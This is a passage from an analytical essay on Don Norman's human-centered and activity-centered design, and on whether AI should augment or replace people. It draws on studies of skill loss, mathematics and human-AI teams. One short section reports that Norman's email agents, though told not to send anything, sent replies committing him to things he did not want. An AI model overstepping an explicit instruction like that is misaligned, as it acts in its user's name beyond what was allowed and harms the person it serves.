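Norman granted this in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005), an earlier column for *Interactions*. Clocks make people eat at mealtimes whether or not they are hungry. Handwriting and typing are unnatural and slow to learn, and violinists often injure themselves from repeating the same movements. These technologies all succeeded, and Norman called the idea that tools adapt to people "nonsense". He proposed activity-centered design, in which designers start from what people are trying to do. An activity is a group of related tasks, such as catching up on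 the day's mail, which involves reading, replying, looking things up and checking a calendar. Designers who study one screen at a time may design each one well and still make the whole sequence miserable to use.

Norman argued that people put up with difficult tools because they fit the activity and because users can understand why the tools work as they do. A violin is hard on the body, but a player can see and hear how the strings relate to the sounds.

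Andrews (2005) pointed out in a reply, *what adapts? technology or people?*, that Norman's examples are very old and that people needed centuries to master them. This is a good objection, because the success of an old tool does not show that its difficulties were necessary. Norman's own column contains a counterexample. The same mark on a musical staff means one note in the treble clef and another in the bass, and musicians have put up with this kind of confusion for about a thousand years. Music doesn't require this confusion, but everyone who might change the notation has already learned it.

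Many readers thought Norman had renounced his earlier work. In a follow-up, *HCD harmful?*, he denied it and said he still wanted products that fit human needs. He argued that human-centered design had become too narrow, with designers putting too much effort into describing imaginary users and too little into what happens when something goes wrong. The designer Mark Rolston, in *The myth of human-centered design*, later accused Norman of oversimplifying the relationship between people and technology, but Norman had already conceded much of this in the 2005 column.

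After these concessions, "technology conforms" is more defensible as the claim that people should have to adapt only when the difficulty comes from the activity itself and the skill is worth the effort. Learning to read clearly meets both conditions, but memorizing which button deletes a message on the office voice-mail system meets neither, because the difficulty comes from a designer's arbitrary choice and the skill is useless on the next system.

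### Which people propose?

The "people" in Norman's motto can want different things, though the word suggests a single group. Norman warns of this in the book with what he calls Grudin's law: when those who benefit from a technology are not those who do the work, it is likely to fail, or people will subvert it. A shared office calendar, for example, saves time for the manager who calls the meetings, but everyone else has to keep it up to date.

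Even the same people can want incompatible things. In the 2005 column Norman praised Southwest Airlines for ignoring its passengers' two most common complaints, which at the time were that it didn't reserve seats or transfer baggage to other airlines. Offering either service would have slowed the turnaround at each airport, and the company relied on fast turnarounds to be cheap and reliable. Passengers kept complaining but still preferred the airline. Norman concluded that a design sometimes needs a "dictator" who overrules the users, in which case people hardly "propose" in the ordinary sense.

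Norman later widened the group of people he thought design should consider. In *Don Norman on humanity-centered design*, an interview with the consulting firm Roland Berger, he said that human-centered design had considered only the person using the product. It had left out the damage from mining and manufacturing, the electronic waste from things that are hard to repair, and systems that hold people's attention to the point of addiction. A phone that suits its owner can still harm people who never use one. Norman develops this approach in *Design for a Better World*, which he discussed on the podcast The Design Psychologist. He also wants designers to work with communities and, where possible, support what they design for themselves.

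This answers the question of who proposes better than anything in the 1993 motto. It fits a water supply or a clinic, where the people affected mostly live in one place, but it is harder to apply to a phone. The buyer wants a cheap phone, the miner wants safer work, and people near the dump want fewer phones thrown away. They live in different countries and will never meet to design anything, so somebody still has to decide whose proposal counts.

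## Artificial intelligence as augmentation or replacement

Artificial intelligence is a harder test of Norman's argument than voice mail or stamp dispensers were, because it can now do work that he thought only people could do. He has written about it since the 1990s, and his view of the machines has changed far more than his view of how people should use them.

### Norman on AI, from the 1990s to 2026

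In the 1990s Norman thought that the original aim of AI research, to simulate human intelligence, was a mistake. *Being Analog* discusses both this mistake and the opposite one, making people behave like computers. Norman argued that a machine that worked like a brain would make the same mistakes as a brain, and he valued his calculator because it made none.

Norman accepted replacement in some cases. In the abstract of a keynote on cars, *The Design of Future Things* (also the title of his 2007 book), he called full automation probably inevitable and expected it to make driving much safer. He thought partial automation was dangerous because an ill-trained driver may have to react within seconds. Until cars were fully automated, he wanted designers to use the technology to extend drivers' abilities.

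Ten years later, in *Design, business models, and human-technology teamwork* (2017), he endorsed a rule from robotics that machines should replace people in work that is dirty, dull or dangerous, and augment them in work that is creative and safe. He described engineering software that takes a designer's requirements for size, weight and strength and proposes shapes for the designer to accept or reject. He also wrote that the combination of a human mind and a smart tool is "far superior to either one alone", and called this the core argument of *Things That Make Us Smart*. His example was mathematics, where the machine does the calculations and the mathematician works out which problems to solve.

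By 2024 chatbots could write fluent text, and Norman used one to shorten a commencement speech. He told the podcast Product Powwow, in its episode *Don Norman*, that it cut some things he cared about, but he could put them back, as he would with a human assistant's draft. He applied the arms-control saying "trust but verify" to such systems. The host read a passage about intelligence amplification, another name for augmentation, from the 1993 book and asked whether AI was moving that way. Norman said yes, but then talked about the weavers who lost their jobs to automated looms.

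He went further in *Imagination Power*, an interview with Imminent, the research center of the translation company Translated. The interview is part of the center's 2026 annual report, which Translated announced in *The Age of Experience in AI* on 24 March 2026. Norman now describes AIs as collaborators rather than tools. He expects them to become capable of everything people do and sometimes to replace people, but he thinks they will mostly help people do things that neither could do alone. He also wants companies to slow down instead of rushing to build ever bigger systems.

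In *Beyond Human Categories* (July 2026), Norman describes AI as a specialist in nearly everything and therefore also a generalist, a combination found in hardly any person. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether AI is intelligent, conscious or capable of empathy, because scientists cannot explain these qualities even in people and AI did not evolve biologically. He recommends treating AI as one node in a system of distributed cognition, an idea he takes from a new book by Jiajie Zhang, his co-author on the puzzle experiments. In his view, people should use AI alongside other sources and check all of them.

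Norman advises against judging AI by human standards but finds it hard to avoid doing so himself, since he calls AI "naive" and says it tries too hard to please. The advice also undercuts his 1993 lists of human and machine traits. Still, distributed cognition offers a way around the question of whether AI thinks, as it did for the speed bugs in Hutchins's cockpit, although a speed bug, unlike AI, stays where the pilot puts it.

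### The email agents

Norman set up several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to sort and summarize his email and draft replies. He told them not to send anything, but they sent the replies anyway, and in some replies agreed to things he did not want to do. He found out when confused friends told him that the messages did not sound like him, and he shut the agents down at once.

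"Trust but verify" doesn't help if the machine acts before anyone can verify. Norman's experiments with Zhang suggest that building the rule into the objects is a better safeguard. Norman had put the ban on sending email in the agents' instructions. An email account that let them save drafts but not send them would have worked like the full cups of coffee in those experiments. But some agents need the dangerous power to do their job. An agent that books flights, for example, has to be able to spend money.

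In 1993, a tool did nothing until someone used it, and that person chose both the problem and the method. An AI agent can choose the method and act on the result. Norman still judges people and tools together, though, and insists that people decide how a technology turns out. He also still believes they have time to adjust. In 2024 he told Product Powwow that such revolutions take decades. In the same conversation he said that chatbots could not even count, and less than two years later an AI model was settling open problems in mathematics. Companies and schools may still take time to adopt AI, but Norman can no longer assume that its abilities will grow slowly.

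### Mathematics and the unoriginal machine

In his human-centered list, Norman calls machines unoriginal, a description that is now out of date. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in a plane. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. Mathematicians would call a colleague original for settling a question that had been open for eighty years, though one can define originality so that no machine could have it.

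People might still contribute something besides answers. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, argued that the real goal is understanding. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding. Whoever solved a famous problem usually had to find a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. When AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks, they may produce answers faster than anyone can draw ideas from those answers. The medalists also point out that teachers set problems so that students will develop by solving them.

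The companies and the medalists disagree partly about what to measure. The companies' benchmarks count solved problems, which reflects what Norman calls the system view. The medalists take his personal view when they ask what happens to a student whose exercises a machine can do. They also take a system view, but they treat the whole community of mathematicians as the system and understanding as its product.

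Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered them in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, a landmark in the study of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Similarly, he says, it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a single person to grasp the whole proof. But the people who wrote the classification understood their own parts of it, whereas an AI may produce a proof before anyone understands any of it. Mathematicians would also have to want to interpret the proof after the famous problem had been solved.

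### What AI does to people's skills

Researchers can test the medalists' worry about students. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave logic puzzles to 124 American adults with university degrees. Each puzzle had five clues that fixed the order of six objects. Everyone worked without help at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then without help again. In the middle phase, 42 people had no AI. The rest could click a button to have a simulated AI, which never made mistakes, reveal the right place for one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points for 43 of these people and 0.18 points for the other 39.

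All three groups improved with practice. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 with expensive help and by 1.32 with cheap help. This order would be expected if help hinders learning, but the difference between no AI and cheap help was not statistically significant. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none. People who spent more of their time reasoning before they asked for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often people asked made no difference to their improvement. However, people chose how long to think, so the more motivated ones may have both reasoned longer and learned more.

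A larger experiment found clearer harm, and a way to avoid most of it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who learned mathematics with one of two AI tools or with none. The study is cited by Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), who argue that handing practice over to AI will almost certainly hold back the learning of skills. Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on practice problems, but 17 percent lower than students without AI on a later exam that none of them could use AI for. The other tool used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Its users scored 127 percent higher on practice problems and did about as well on the exam as students without AI.

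This supports Norman's view that much of the harm comes from design. But even the better tool left students no better at mathematics on their own, so it fails Krakauer's test, which the abacus passes.

Experienced people may lose skills as well. Scientific American describes a study of doctors who examine the colon for growths that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent in the three months after, according to a blog post by Acharya. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to groups at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says the finding needs confirmation.

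Jakob Nielsen, who co-founded Nielsen Norman Group with Norman, thinks most research of this kind studies the wrong condition. In *UX Roundup* (September 2026), he calls the logic-puzzle experiment a "confiscation study", in which researchers give people a tool, take it away and measure the decline. Carpenters, by contrast, keep their hammers after an apprenticeship. He argues that many jobs now depend on spotting the wrong line in a budget and none on adding long numbers by hand, so researchers should measure how well people direct and correct AI.

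Nielsen has a point about tools that are always available and always right. But people who correct an AI have to recognize a wrong answer, and they may have learned to do so by solving similar problems themselves. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) agree with him that expertise is turning into the ability to direct machines and answer for the results. But they fear that AI is also removing the entry-level work where people acquire the necessary judgment. A fair test would keep the AI available, let it make occasional mistakes, and check whether people who learned with it catch more of them than people who learned without it. Wu and colleagues could not test this because their AI never erred.

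AI could also erode shared knowledge while helping each person who uses it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model. The MIT Stone Center gives the example of a programmer who tracks down a rare bug, mainly to fix one program, but who may also post the solution on a public forum, where it helps others. If an AI agent supplies the fix, the programmer saves the effort but has no solution to post. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. If the AI is accurate enough and people respond by sharply cutting their own effort, general knowledge dwindles to nothing, and personal advice is useless without it. Making AI more accurate therefore helps up to a point and then does harm.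 Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting its accuracy, but they also find that better pooling of what people learn always helps.

The collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured this. It cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, but fewer posts on a forum do not necessarily mean that the world has lost knowledge. The paper also objects that AI in the model cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues let AI do so in an extension, where knowledge shrinks but does not vanish as long as AI is an imperfect substitute for human effort. Given the mathematics of 2026, the extension is more realistic than the main model. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out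 older people who could pass on what they know.

### The case for replacement

Norman's claim that person and machine together beat either one alone is often false. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. Pairing tended to help when the person was stronger than the AI and to hurt when the AI was stronger. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people got 81 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent.

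Those systems were weaker than today's, and cases like the hotel reviews will probably become more common as AI improves. Suppose a human reviewer corrects 40 percent of an AI's wrong answers but changes 3 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 80 answers in 100 right, the reviewer corrects 8 and spoils 2 or 3, so the score rises to about 86. If the AI gets 95 right, the same reviewer, at the same cost, corrects 2 and spoils almost 3, so the score falls to about 94.

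Where AI does better alone, keeping a person involved harms the patient or customer the work is meant to serve. It also makes someone watch a reliable machine for rare mistakes, which Bainbridge and Norman both say people do badly. Norman's argument about cars supports this, since he thought full automation was safer than partial automation.

Replacement also frees people to do other things. Norman told Product Powwow about a radiologist who would be glad to let a machine read the scans, because he used to see patients and now looks at screens all day. Automated looms made cloth so cheap that people found many new uses for it.

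Nothing guarantees that the work left to people will stay theirs. Licklider already expected his partnership of people and computers to be temporary. *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* (Nielsen, 2026) predicts that by 2030 AI will beat people at every user-experience task with a checkable result. People would be left with deciding what is worth doing and getting the team to agree.

### The case for augmentation

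A defender of augmentation can accept these results and still object to how the work was divided. The imaginary reviewer did harm by second-guessing every answer. Norman describes a phone system for women with breastfeeding problems that gives advice in simple cases and refers doubtful ones to a physician. A person who sees only the doubtful cases has fewer chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. The form of the help also matters. Wu and colleagues cite chess research in which the effects depended on whether the AI gave players instructions or directed their attention.

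People also have information that the machine lacks. A doctor may know a patient's history and wishes, as Norman points out, and his friends knew how he writes. An average score also counts all errors equally, although one unwanted promise sent in someone's name can do more damage than many clumsy sentences.

Whether replacement frees people, as promised, depends on who they are. The radiologist expects to keep his job, but the weavers lost theirs, and Norman says that people in their position are often too old for the new work or lack the education for it. Those who stayed in the mills walked around looking for broken threads, so the worker became "the assistant to the machine".

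Even an AI that is better than people at everything costs money to run, so it makes economic sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people. This argument from comparative advantage is sound, but it supports giving people and machines separate tasks rather than having them work together on the same task. It also doesn't establish how well the people's tasks will pay.

### Where the two cases part

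Much of the disagreement is about whether a person can still improve on what the machine does alone. Experiments can answer this for one task at a time, but the result may change with the next model, so neither side can win the argument in general.

Whether AI should augment or replace people depends partly on what the work is for, which better experiments will not settle. A patient wants the right diagnosis and has little reason to care who makes it. A student's exercise is valuable only for what the student learns, so having a machine solve it is of no use. Mathematical research is valuable both for its results and for what people learn from it. An engineer may only need the result, but *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) says that the discipline's primary goal is to expand human understanding, and no machine can reach that goal while leaving people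 out.

The two sides also differ over how much to spend on maintaining skills that people rarely need. If an AI is wrong once in a thousand cases, a clinic may decide that keeping its doctors in practice costs more than the errors they would catch. Someone who worries about rare disasters, or about the system failing everywhere at once, will want to pay for the practice anyway.

Norman's rule that machines should take over dull work does not resolve this, because beginners often learn by doing dull work. A junior accountant who checks hundreds of invoices may learn to notice when one looks wrong. An employer who automates the checking saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of experienced accountants comes years later and may affect a different employer.
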